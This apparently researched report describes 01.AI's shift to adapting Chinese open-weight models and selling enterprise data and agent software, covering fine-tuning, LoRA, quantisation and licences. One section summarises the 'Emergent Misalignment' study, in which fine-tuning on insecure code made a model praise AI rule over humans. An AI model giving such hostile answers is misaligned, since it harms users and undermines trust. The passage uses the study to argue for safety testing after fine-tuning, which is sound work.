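# 01.AI's enterprise business: fine-tuned open-weight models and data software

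## 01.AI and what it sold by July 2026

01.AI (零一万物) is a Chinese AI company that Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing in May 2023. Lee had earlier run Google in Greater China, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and, in 2009, started the venture-capital firm Sinovation Ventures. 01.AI set out to build large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and reason. By July 2026 it had stopped building them from scratch. Instead, it adapted models released by other Chinese developers for each client and sold them with software that combines the client's scattered data. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, based on an interview Lee gave Bloomberg that month, put the staff at about 240 and the share of business from outside China at roughly half.

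### From the Yi models to DeepSeek

01.AI named its first models Yi and released a bilingual one in November 2023 for anyone to download. The business news site KrASIA interpreted the free release as word-of-mouth marketing for closed models, which customers can use only through the developer and which were supposed to bring in the money. Investors, including Alibaba's cloud unit, backed the plan. The company's valuation passed $1 billion within eight months of its founding, according to 虎嗅's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练，全面转向政企AI定制化服务* (2026), a critical account on a Chinese business site. *Company Overview*, the company's own English-language history, gives the figure as six months.

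The first closed model, Yi-Large, followed in May 2024. KrASIA reported a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), while the company's history now lists 100 billion. Lee soon decided the model was neither fast nor cheap. In Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), a translated interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, Lee dates the decision to drop an even larger successor to May or June 2024. The company turned to Yi-Lightning, released in October 2024. By Lee's figures, it ran several times faster than Yi-Large and cost a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

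Most of the people who trained 01.AI's models then left. In mid-December 2024 the company told its model-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, Lee said in a 36Kr interview published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. By the end of the month the trainers had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's model division, and Alibaba Cloud had absorbed the infrastructure team. The move was formally arranged through a joint laboratory, which Alibaba led. Lee denied that 01.AI had sold itself or its assets, but would not tell LatePost whether Alibaba had paid anything beyond taking on the staff. 01.AI kept small training and infrastructure teams.

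Lee's case for the move was mostly about money. Lee told LatePost that renting 5,000 to 10,000 of the chips that train large models costs $200–300 million a year, and that a start-up losing five, ten or twenty times its revenue will not survive its investors' questions. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over RMB 100 million, about $14 million, so the chips alone would have cost roughly 14 to 21 times its income. Lee also gave LatePost a technical reason, that extra computing power was producing smaller and smaller improvements, but told 36Kr the same week that the decision did not stem from doubts about scaling. The cost argument is the more reliable explanation because it appears in both interviews and does not depend on any view of scaling.

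In January 2025 Lee insisted that 01.AI would continue pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns language from scratch, for models no larger than Yi-Lightning, and mentioned that a second version was in the works. But Lee also told LatePost that a company should stop being obsessed with pre-training once its own no longer beat the open models.

About two weeks later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. 01.AI built it into PopAi, its productivity tool for users abroad, in February. On 17 March it launched Wanzhi (万智), a platform to help companies run DeepSeek's models. (It had used the same name for a chatbot that Fortune (2024) covered the previous May.) Lv (2025), in *China’s 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek*, lists the obstacles Lee saw for a company wanting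 to use these models unaided: it needs particular chips and data-security measures, finished applications on top of the model, and help tuning the model to its own work. Most of what 01.AI sold afterwards met one of those needs.

In July 2026 Lee attributed 01.AI's change of business to the "DeepSeek moment", according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026). That fits the decision to build on other developers' models. But 01.AI had already scaled back its plans for lack of money before DeepSeek released R1, retreating from very large models and transferring staff to Alibaba.

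01.AI gave up the rest of its old business in stages. In early 2025 it was spinning off its video-editing project and planned to do the same with its digital-human unit, TechNode reported, citing 36Kr. In September 2026 its public platform stopped offering model trials and access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). In January 2025 Lee told LatePost that 01.AI did not sell to businesses abroad, but eighteen months later he told Bloomberg that about half its business came from abroad.

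### Open weights, fine-tuning, private deployment, agents

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, and others may download and run it under a licence. Customers of a closed model send their questions to the developer's machines, because the developer keeps the file. 01.AI's base models, the ones it starts from, come from three open-weight families: DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, and GLM from the Beijing company Z.AI (also called Zhipu).

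Fine-tuning means training the base model further on a much smaller set of examples so that it fits a particular task, language or company. An insurer might use past claims and its staff's decisions on them. The weights change slightly, and the model keeps most of its existing abilities. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pre-training costs, which is why a company of 240 people can do it.

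Private deployment means running the model and the software around it on machines that the client controls, so sensitive documents stay on those machines. The Next Web reported that enterprise buyers increasingly insist on this, and 01.AI installs its software on the client's premises for that reason. Open weights let a seller that has no model of its own offer private deployment, because it can copy the model file onto the client's servers.

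An agent is a model that uses tools and company systems to carry out a task in several steps. When asked about a late delivery, a plain chatbot drafts a reply, while an agent can look up the order, check the stock, write to the warehouse and record what it did. An agent can also do damage, so the software that sets its permissions and logs its actions is part of the product.

The client could download the same base model for free, so 01.AI has to charge for the adaptation, the data software, the applications or the people. A buyer should ask which of those would be hard to get elsewhere.

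### The July 2026 range

The Chinese tech blogger 阑夕 once joked, in a post that 虎嗅 quotes, that nobody in the world could explain in one sentence what 01.AI does, Lee included. The company's clearest attempt is its press text of 7 July 2026, which 财经网's *李开复携“一号位 AI” 产品亮相，帮老板们做决策改善财报* (2026) carried. It names three platforms and three applications. The home page, *Make AI Work*, adds consulting and engineers who work at the client's site. Stacked from the machinery up to the people, the offer looks like this:

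| Layer | Name on the English pages | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| XCS | (not in the company's English history) | Trains models and runs the trained ones, on a single platform. |
| Wanzhi (万智) | WorldWise | Builds and manages agents, which the company markets as digital employees. |
| Wance (万策) | TrueNorth | Assembles the facts behind a business decision from the client's systems, then tracks the actions that follow. |
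| Executive applications | Boss AI, TopSales AI, Investor AI | Put that information in front of a chief executive, a head of sales or a head of investment. |
| Consulting | Strategy Consultation | Settles with the client's leadership which problems to tackle and in what order. |
| Forward-deployed engineers | FDE | Work at the client's site to connect data, build prototypes and test the system in use. |

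We can safely infer that WorldWise is the English name for Wanzhi and TrueNorth is the English name for Wance, because the company ties the launches of both WorldWise and Wanzhi to DeepSeek and lists the same three applications for TrueNorth and Wance. The Chinese names of the second and third applications translate more literally as Sales Champion AI and Investment Officer AI.

The newer sales pitch depends on the Wance layer, which relies on an enterprise ontology. This is a machine-readable description of a company's customers, contracts, people and processes that specifies how they relate and which actions the software may take on them. In the press text, Lee compares a model without an ontology to a brilliant graduate on the first day at work, who cannot yet make good decisions because he does not know the company. Lee also calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China", after the American data-software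 firm that made this approach well known.

The platforms overlap more than the table suggests. The first version of Wanzhi already included tools for deploying and fine-tuning models, which the July map lists under XCS. The company's HKTDC exhibitor listing, *WorldWise Enterprise LLM Platform*, describes Wanzhi as covering everything from deployment and fine-tuning to building applications. Version 2.0 added agents, and Pandaily's *01.AI Ushers in a New Leadership Era* reports more than 30 types of them, under the label "Super Employees". Version 2.5 added agents that work together. The company proposes that investment clients use Wanzhi and Wance together to gather project files, business plans and due-diligence papers into one base of facts (*Scenario Solutions / Investment*). The layers therefore describe how 01.AI arranged its catalogue in July 2026, but they are a poor guide to what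 clients are billed for separately.

### Announced, launched or delivered

The company's own wording leaves it unclear whether customers could buy Wance in July 2026. In its press text of 7 July, the company announced the three applications as launched but described the Wance platform underneath them as "about to launch" (即将推出). A photograph in the same text shows Lee at the Wance AI media launch, according to the caption. Press reports later that month described the data software as an existing product. By 18 November, the company's *News* page carried a headline announcing the launch of TrueNorth, listed just before its items from the July conference in Shanghai where Lee spoke to Bloomberg. The company evidently came to count the July event as the launch.

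The applications were further along, to varying degrees. The company said that several large international clients, all confidential, were developing Boss AI functions jointly with it, and that the first of these projects had been delivered and deployed. It also said that several leading investment firms had begun to use Investment Officer AI. For Sales Champion AI, it cited its own sales results. None of this describes a finished package that a customer could download and install. In July a client could probably commission a Boss AI project and receive parts of Wance within it, whether or not the platform was ready to be sold alone. The product page, *TrueNorth Enterprise AI Decision Hub*, has no price, release date or technical documentation that would help settle this.

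### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything public about this business comes from Lee or the company's press office. The January 2025 interviews are long, and the interviewers pressed for answers. The July 2026 reports are mostly short retellings of one Bloomberg conversation, so four articles that agree may amount to a single statement by Lee. They also differ on what he was measuring. The Next Web and Semafor wrote that half of the company's "business" came from abroad, while the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported in *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* that half of its revenue did. The difference matters because "business" could mean signed contracts, which can differ widely from booked revenue at a company that sells long projects.

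The main critical accounts are two commentaries that 虎嗅 republished from WeChat. The later one, 虎嗅's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), argues that Lee had always described the combination of models, infrastructure and applications as the company's defence against rivals, but handed most of the models and infrastructure to Alibaba before the applications were working. It also gives the only figure said to have been checked externally, audited revenue of RMB 250 million for 2025. That is better evidence than an interview, but the commentary reports it second-hand, without the underlying accounts.

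A prospectus, which a company publishes before it lists its shares, would replace much of this with audited detail, but none was publicly known by late November 2026. At the end of October, the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest several hundred million yuan in 01.AI, and the company agreed to move its headquarters there. 金融界's *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026) reported then that 01.AI had not yet listed and was aiming to do so in 2027. The mid-November announcements on the company's News page included no listing document either.

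01.AI may still have filed, because Hong Kong accepts confidential applications. Its rival Moonshot AI reportedly used that route in September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI had yet to publish its first annual results and that its financial year ends in December, so outsiders will have no full accounts to read before 2027 unless a prospectus appears sooner.

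## Adapting other developers' open-weight models

Three days after 01.AI launched Wanzhi in March 2025, Lee told Bloomberg's China Show that DeepSeek's model was like the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system. Office workers can't use a kernel without menus and programs. Lee said 01.AI would supply the equivalent software for AI models, because models trained at huge expense were becoming interchangeable while the software around them was not.

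The comparison leaves out the work on the kernel itself. For each client, someone has to choose a model, check its licence, prepare the client's data, train the model on it, test the result, compress it and install it. They have to repeat much of this when a better model comes out.

### Choosing the base model

Wanzhi launched with DeepSeek's full range of models, including V3 and R1. It also supported Qwen and 01.AI's own Yi models, according to *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption* (zhangxinyue, 2025). GLM, the third family 01.AI now uses, was not on that list.

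At first, clients asked Lee which model to pick. By July 2026, he said in 钛媒体's interview *李开复亮出“中国版Palantir”底牌*, they had too many to choose from, and a model that led a ranking might soon lose its place. Lee compared the choice to buying office computers, where a chief executive trusts the IT department to pick the chips. 01.AI therefore sells model selection and "scheduling", which presumably means sending each request to a suitable model. Clients plausibly want this, but 01.AI could also pick whichever model is cheapest to run. A client can guard against that by keeping its own test questions with known answers.

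Because XCS both trains and runs models, a client with a single small cluster could train models at night and use them to answer staff questions by day. The company's English-language history lists a certificate from a Chinese telecoms research academy for an "appliance" that does both, and XCS may be the software it runs.

The best-documented model 01.AI has helped to make is AlemLLM, which Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology park, customised for the Kazakh language with 01.AI's technical support. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion of its 247 billion parameters for any given word. Astana Hub does not name the base model in its description. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's size and layout unchanged, which rules out DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and Alibaba's large Qwen3 model, which also uses 22 billion but has 94 layers to AlemLLM's 56.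 The most likely base is an unreleased model of 01.AI's own. If so, the company's showcase abroad came from the model-building business it was leaving, and is weak evidence of how well it adapts other developers' models.

### Reading the licence

Under the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, a company may modify a model, sell the result and keep its changes secret. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, and AlemLLM is under Apache 2.0. But terms can differ within a model family. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, but put the largest under a separate licence and restricted one of the small ones to research.

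Whoever adapts a model can also add conditions. ISSAI, a Kazakh university institute, built KazLLM on Meta's Llama 3.1 and allows only non-commercial research and academic use. Meta's licence lets nearly all companies use Llama commercially, so ISSAI added the ban on commercial use. A Kazakh bank could build a product on AlemLLM but would need separate permission to use KazLLM. When 01.AI starts from a model that someone else has already adapted, it has to check both the original developer's terms and those added by the adapter.

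### Preparing data and training the model

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The training data are pairs, each made of a request and the answer that a good employee would give. For an insurer, the request might be a claim file and the answer a decision with reasons. The model reads the request and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. In symbols, it minimises

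L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer.

The model learns whatever the answers contain, including bad decisions. Before training, the engineers have to delete duplicates, remove personal details and ask experienced staff to correct past mistakes. They also have to keep some cases out of the training data for testing, because the model may score well on cases it has memorised.

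Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages, or about 1.12 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and for each chosen matrix W, LoRA computes

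W' = W + BA,

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 8,192. Together they have 262,144, or 0.39% of the original. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as its developer released it. Afterwards an engineer can add BA into W permanently, or store it separately and keep one base model with a different small file for each department.

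This saving limits what fine-tuning can change, because a rank-16 correction can alter the matrix in only 16 independent directions. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added numbers could hold. Most company projects should involve little enough data for LoRA to match full fine-tuning, but teaching a model a language it barely knows may require too much. 01.AI's product descriptions mention fine-tuning without naming the method.

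### When to train and when to look things up

Often a client can use retrieval instead of further training. Software searches the client's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights do not change, and when a price list is updated, someone replaces the file.

Retrieval usually works better than fine-tuning for supplying a model with facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events that happened after their training ended. The 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral answered 48% correctly unaided. Further training on texts about the events raised that to 59% at best, while retrieval from the same texts raised it to 88%. The models were small and are now old, and the training used plain text rather than question-and-answer pairs. Even so, retrieval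 is more practical for a client's contracts and stock levels, which change daily, because fine-tuning would mean retraining the model every day.

Fine-tuning works better for teaching a repeated task with a fixed form of answer, such as sorting complaints or extracting fields from a document. *LoRA Land* (2024), by Zhao and colleagues at Predibase, fine-tuned ten small base models separately on each of 31 tasks. On average, the 310 resulting models scored 34 points higher than their base models and 10 points higher than GPT-4, then a leading closed model. The 10-point lead is weak evidence about today's best models, because Predibase sold fine-tuning and GPT-4 is long out of date. The 34-point gain over the base models is more likely to still hold.

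Wanzhi offers both methods. According to zhangxinyue, the company said in March 2025 that adding models to its retrieval software to reword the question and re-sort the search results improved recall (the share of relevant passages found) by 60% and accuracy by 30%. These figures are nearly useless without the starting level or the test documents. A 30% improvement could take accuracy from 50% to 65% or from 70% to 91%.

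### What the Kazakh scores show about adaptation

Astana Hub's tests of AlemLLM and its rivals are a rare side-by-side comparison in a language that general models handle less well. Each of the first three columns shows the average score on the same six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. The last column shows the score on one of those tests, a set of school mathematics problems. All scores are out of 100.

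| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English | School maths (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| KazLLM 70B, adapted from Llama 3.1 | 76.6 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 80.8 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| Yi-Lightning | 81.2 | 83.4 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| AlemLLM | 82.6 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |

KazLLM scored almost 13 points higher than Llama in Kazakh, a large gain, but still finished behind GPT-4o, R1 and Yi-Lightning, three general models that nobody had adapted specifically to Kazakh. In this table, a better base model made more difference than extensive adaptation.

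KazLLM's mathematics score fell by eight points in English, seven in Russian and one in Kazakh, even though its averages in Russian and English hardly changed. A client that checked only the averages would have missed the loss. Researchers call this forgetting, because training on new material overwrites some of what the model could do before. The comparison is imperfect, since ISSAI may have started from a different variant of Llama than the one in the table.

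AlemLLM came first in all three languages. It led Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's own general model, by 1.4 points in Kazakh, 1.4 in Russian and 1.2 in English. A model improved mainly by customisation for Kazakh should have a clearly larger lead in that language, so AlemLLM looks more like a slightly better general model than a Kazakh specialist. However, Astana Hub chose and ran the six tests itself, and none of them measures how well a model writes Kazakh.

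### Testing what training can break

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can undo that training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect also appeared, though less strongly, in open-weight models, including one from the Qwen family.

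Ordinary business data, such as an insurer's claim files, should do less damage than sabotaged code. But the researchers got hostile answers without asking for them, so the sensible precaution is to run the same safety tests before and after training, along with tests of the client's task and general skills. For AlemLLM, Astana Hub published only the six ability tests, with a warning that the model may produce inaccurate, biased or unsafe content.

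### Fitting the model onto the client's machines

Private deployment depends above all on memory, because the chips that run a model must hold all its weights. Each weight normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantisation compresses the model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Storing each weight in eight bits halves the memory needed, and using four bits cuts it to a quarter.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
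|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 247 billion (AlemLLM) | 494 GB | 247 GB | 124 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

These figures cover the weights alone. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the documents and the number of simultaneous users. Alibaba Cloud's *Quick start* guide to its 32-billion-parameter QwQ model calls for a chip with 96 GB of memory, 1.5 times the size of the weights. Compressed versions run on cheaper chips.

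AlemLLM's mixture-of-experts design uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. Any of the model's 247 billion parameters may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to stay loaded. Astana Hub's instructions spread the model across eight chips, with about 62 GB of weights on each. A second set of instructions compresses the weights to 8 bits, which halves the memory they need.

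Four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding always loses some detail. The loss is often small, but it varies by task. The tests have to be run again on the compressed model because that is the one the client's staff will use.

A company can run a model with 70 billion parameters on a single large chip if the weights are stored at 4 bits. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*). Even at 4 bits, its weights do not fit in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which is about 1.1 TB in total. A government can run a model this large. NITEC, Kazakhstan's state IT company, for example, lists a national supercomputer built on H200s. A mid-sized manufacturer will probably have to choose a smaller model.

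Many Chinese clients also want or need Chinese chips, because the United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best ones. Wanzhi has offered Huawei's Ascend chips as an option since its launch. Both makes of chip can use the same file of weights, but they need different software to do the calculations, and engineers have to adapt that software to each model design and compression format. Huawei Cloud's *Supported Models* list, from November 2025, therefore shows support separately for every combination of model and format. A new base model may run well on Nvidia chips immediately but on Ascend only later, or only in some formats. On the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB of memory, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least three chips at 16 bits and could fit on one at 4 bits. The adaptation is tedious, specialised work, and a client without its own AI engineers has good reason to pay for it.

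Lv reported that 01.AI first sold Wanzhi as hardware and software together, at prices that Lee said were below its main competitors'. Owning the installation also protects clients from the seller's decisions, because a model on a client's own server keeps running if the seller closes its service. When 01.AI announced the closure of its public model platform on 10 August 2026, customers had to move, though the company offered a transition period and refunds, according to the Chinese technology site ITBear.

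### How far behind the closed models

Lee estimated in an interview that Chinese open-weight models are six to 12 months behind those of the biggest American companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). He sells software built on these models and benefits if the gap looks small. A year earlier, in October 2025, the research group Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference does not prove the gap has widened, because Epoch measured benchmark scores for open-weight models from any country, while Lee gave a general impression.

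A model's popularity is a poor guide to its ability. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese models had led weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, for 29 consecutive weeks by mid-November 2026. Price explains part of this lead, and the count excludes many large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

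A lag of six to 12 months is a reasonable planning figure for the best open models, but a client that can only run a much smaller model is further behind. Whether the lag matters depends on the job. A model that sorts complaints well today will sort them just as well next year. The lag matters more for agents, because errors compound across steps. A ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

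When a better base model arrives, the old fine-tuning does not carry over. The correction BA fits only the weights it was trained on, and adding it to another model's weights would produce nonsense even if the dimensions matched. The engineers have to train, test and compress again. They can reuse the cleaned examples, the test questions, the connections to the client's systems and the enterprise ontology. These parts are worth owning, and a careful client would make sure the contract gives it the examples and test questions.

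### Cheap for 01.AI and for everyone else

Free base models spare 01.AI a chip bill that Lee had put at $200–300 million a year, but they spare its competitors the same bill. In June 2026, 虎嗅 listed 01.AI's dependence on open source for technical progress among the company's hidden problems, saying that giving up its own base models had also left it with thinner defences against rivals.

Other companies and institutes do the same work. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built its own industry model from Chinese open-source models and its production-line data, a senior vice president told People's Daily. BOE is the kind of large industrial company that 01.AI would like as a client. AI Singapore worked with Alibaba on a Qwen-based model for South-East Asian languages, so a model's developer can take on a national project without a middleman. Baichuan, another Chinese start-up that once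 trained its own large models, fine-tuned its medical model from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, according to *Large Language Model*, a documentation page for a free program that runs models. In Kazakhstan, where 01.AI has its showcase, ISSAI has published a Kazakh version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

The fine-tuning tools are free as well. The ms-swift toolkit supports many open models, so a competent engineer can start a LoRA run without writing the training program. Cloud companies, including Alibaba, offer the whole process as a paid service.

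When asked in July what was hardest to copy, Lee told 钛媒体 that his own contacts had helped at the start, but that the advantage was now a system built up over many projects, in which 01.AI had learned what clients have in common and turned it into a product. He did not name the models as the hardest part to copy. The company's launch text from the same day also describes the model as just one of four parts of its decision software, alongside the ontology, live business information and controls on what agents may do.

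That is a fair answer, but it means the critics are right about the model layer. Choosing, training and compressing models takes skill, but thousands of engineers have that skill. 01.AI can charge a fee for this work on each project, but the work is unlikely to keep rivals out. Any lasting advantage therefore has to come from the data software or the company's access to clients.

Lee's comparison with Windows also leaves out that Microsoft owns the Windows kernel. 01.AI is closer to a company that sells support for Linux, a free operating system whose kernel anyone may use. Such companies can do well, but they have to justify their prices to customers who know that the core is free.

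### If the suppliers stop giving models away

In March 2025 Lee expected the Chinese market to shrink to about three developers of large models: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. That would have left 01.AI with few sources of open-weight models, but it has not happened so far. MiniMax and Z.AI, which makes GLM, both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Gordon reported that Moonshot was raising money in July at a valuation of just over $30 billion, and in November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. While several developers are competing, one that stops releasing its weights loses users to the others.

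But the money also changes what the suppliers need. Lee's confidence in DeepSeek rested partly on its founder's wealth, which Lee told Bloomberg was enough to keep funding the company at its current level. In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raising $7.4 billion, and it is reportedly planning to list in 2027. Its commercial investors accepted a five-year ban on selling their shares and received no voting rights, which protects the founder's freedom to keep giving models away. A state fund did receive voting rights and is not subject to the ban. Listed companies have to show revenue, and suppliers of open models earn theirs from cloud access and from agent platforms and fine-tuning, the two businesses 01.AI is in.

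Some developers of open-weight models have kept other models closed. 01.AI released the closed Yi-Large in 2024, after its open-weight Yi models. In 2025, Alibaba published the weights of most of its Qwen3 models but not those of the largest, Qwen3-Max.

If developers suddenly stopped releasing open weights, 01.AI's clients could keep using the models they already have. Copies released under MIT or Apache terms stay usable even if the developer changes the licence for later versions. The harm would come gradually, as those models fell further behind newer ones. 01.AI could move clients to another model family, which would require retraining, or pay a supplier for the right to install closed weights. It could hardly go back to training large models itself, because most of the people who did that now work for Alibaba.

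Suppliers seem more likely to restrict their open releases than to end them. They might publish small models and keep the best ones, delay the free release by some months, or charge companies that resell their work. China's draft export controls add another uncertainty for clients abroad. Any of these restrictions would force 01.AI to pay more for its models or offer older ones, while competing for the same clients with the companies that make them.

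## The platform that describes a company to the model

Wance is meant to give a model the facts and definitions that an experienced manager already knows. 01.AI's executive applications cannot run without it, according to 李代丽's (2026) report for the technology site IT168, *李开复携“一号位AI”进场，企业关系型Agent帮老板改善财报*.

### Why a capable model gets the company wrong

Lee told 虎嗅 in June 2026 that people liked DeepSeek on their phones, but often nobody used it once a company had installed it. The model had no information about who reported to whom, who had the final say on which decision, or what changed when a vice-president left. Much of that information is in people's heads, in meetings and in Excel files. The brilliant graduate in Lee's comparison would need three to six months to learn it.

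Suppose a chief executive asks whether the company will meet its second-quarter target. The sales system, or CRM, lists the open deals, and the finance system has the invoices and payments. The personnel system shows that two engineers on the largest project have resigned. In a meeting transcript, a customer hints that the order may slip to July. The answer depends on all four sources, which may use different names for the same customer. The CRM might have a trading name, the invoice a legal name and the transcript "the Suzhou people".

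A model that can open all four systems still has to know what the entries mean. In *The knowledge layer for enterprise AI*, Barrasa gives the example of a database field in which "status = 2" means that an account is suspended pending review. The analysts know this, but nobody wrote it down where a model would look. (Barrasa works for Neo4j, which sells databases for this kind of knowledge.) A strong agent with access to the application's source code might find the meaning there, but it can't find a convention that the finance team remembers and never wrote down.

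Putting all the raw records into the prompt does not solve this. 01.AI's page for Lee's book, *AI Native*, warns of "garbage in, garbage out". If one record lists delivery in eight weeks and another in 16, the model needs some basis for choosing one over the other.

### The four parts of Wance

01.AI compares the parts of Wance to a brain, a map, a satellite navigation system and an operating system, with the language model as the brain.

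The platform describes a company through an enterprise ontology. 01.AI's home page, *Make AI Work*, lists the ontology's contents as people, assets, processes, events and decision logic, all turned into "computable business objects". Alibaba Cloud's *Ontology building*, the manual for a competing product, uses more precise terms. An object type is a kind of thing, such as a customer or a contract, with its properties. A link type is a relation between things, such as "signed by". An action type is a change the software may make, such as approving a discount. Palantir likewise describes its ontology as a representation of a company's decisions as well as its data.

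01.AI uses the term "dynamic context" for the current state of everything the ontology describes. For example, the ontology might specify that a large contract needs two approvals, and the dynamic context would record that a particular contract got its first approval on Tuesday and is waiting for the second.

The operating system turns a judgment into action. The press text of 7 July lists its functions as scheduling tasks, coordinating agents, connecting to the client's systems, testing actions in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm), inheriting permissions and logging what happens. Inheriting permissions presumably means that an agent working for a salesperson can open only the files the salesperson can open.

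At the launch, 01.AI also described Wance as two engines (智东西, *零一万物掏出4款企业AI产品，订单暴增5倍*, 2026). The first turns the company's daily data into facts. The second compares the company's position with its goals every day, assigns several agents to work on the gaps, checks their reasoning for flaws and recommends decisions. The results of those decisions go back into the first engine as new data.

智东西 uses "Ontology 2.0" for the engine that tracks current data, while *AI Native* uses it for the map and lists real-time context separately. This may not matter technically, since the engine and the map need the same identifiers for the same customers. But a client whose contract specifies "Ontology 2.0" should ask for a list of what that includes.

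### From raw records to "decision-level facts"

01.AI names four steps for turning a raw record into what it calls a "decision-level fact" (决策级事实): extraction, alignment, checking and attribution. It gives no method for any of them, but the usual techniques are well known. One sentence from a set of meeting minutes shows where each can fail: "Wang said the machines could be there in eight weeks if the factory confirmed."

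Extraction turns the sentence into a structured record, with Wang as the speaker, eight weeks as the delivery time and the factory's confirmation as a condition. Language models are good at this, which is the main reason such systems can now use meetings and emails as well as databases. But if the model drops the condition, the record will show a firm promise that Wang never made.

Alignment connects the record to the right things on the map. If the company employs four people called Wang, the software has to work out which one the record refers to. It also has to work out which deal the meeting was about, and whether the eight weeks run from the meeting or from the signing of the contract.

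Checking means comparing the record with other sources. If the draft contract allows 12 weeks, managers need to have decided beforehand whether a draft contract outranks the minutes of a later meeting, because the model should not be left to improvise that decision. Outside sources can expose an error that every internal copy repeats. 01.AI's *Investment* page lists company registrations, legal records and policy information among such sources.

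The last step is ambiguous because the Chinese word, 归因, can mean tracing a statement to its source or working out the cause of an event. The first meaning fits the company's page for its sales application, *TopSales AI*, where it promises that every judgment will link to underlying material such as CRM records, meeting notes and contract terms. A manager can check a source by opening it, but showing that a customer left because of the price takes much more than a link to a document in which somebody mentioned the price.

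01.AI does not define a decision-level fact either. A sensible reading is a statement that identifies the people and things involved, has a date and a source, and has been found consistent with the other records. To qualify, "Delivery in eight weeks" would have to be expanded to something like "On 17 August Wang offered delivery eight weeks after signing, subject to the factory's confirmation, which had not arrived by 1 September."

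### A deal with an 80% chance of closing

智东西 recounted a sales example that 01.AI used at the July launch. In it, the CRM lists a deal as being in negotiation, with an 80% chance of closing. But the buyer's decision-maker hasn't attended any meetings, three meetings have produced three versions of the delivery terms, and the delivery team has reserved nobody for the work. Even if the customer signs, the seller may never collect the money.

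**The data model below is an illustration, not 01.AI's own, and its names, dates and amounts are fictional.** In the example, the date is 1 September, and a machine maker hopes to sell packaging machines to a food company.

| Object | Where the data comes from | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | CRM | Negotiation stage, 80%, RMB 12 million, signing due on 30 September |
| Person | CRM contacts and notes on the buyer's organisation | Chen, finance director; Liu, purchasing manager |
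| Meeting | Calendar and minutes | 4, 17 and 28 August |
| Delivery term | Minutes | 12 weeks, then 8, then 16, all counted from signing |
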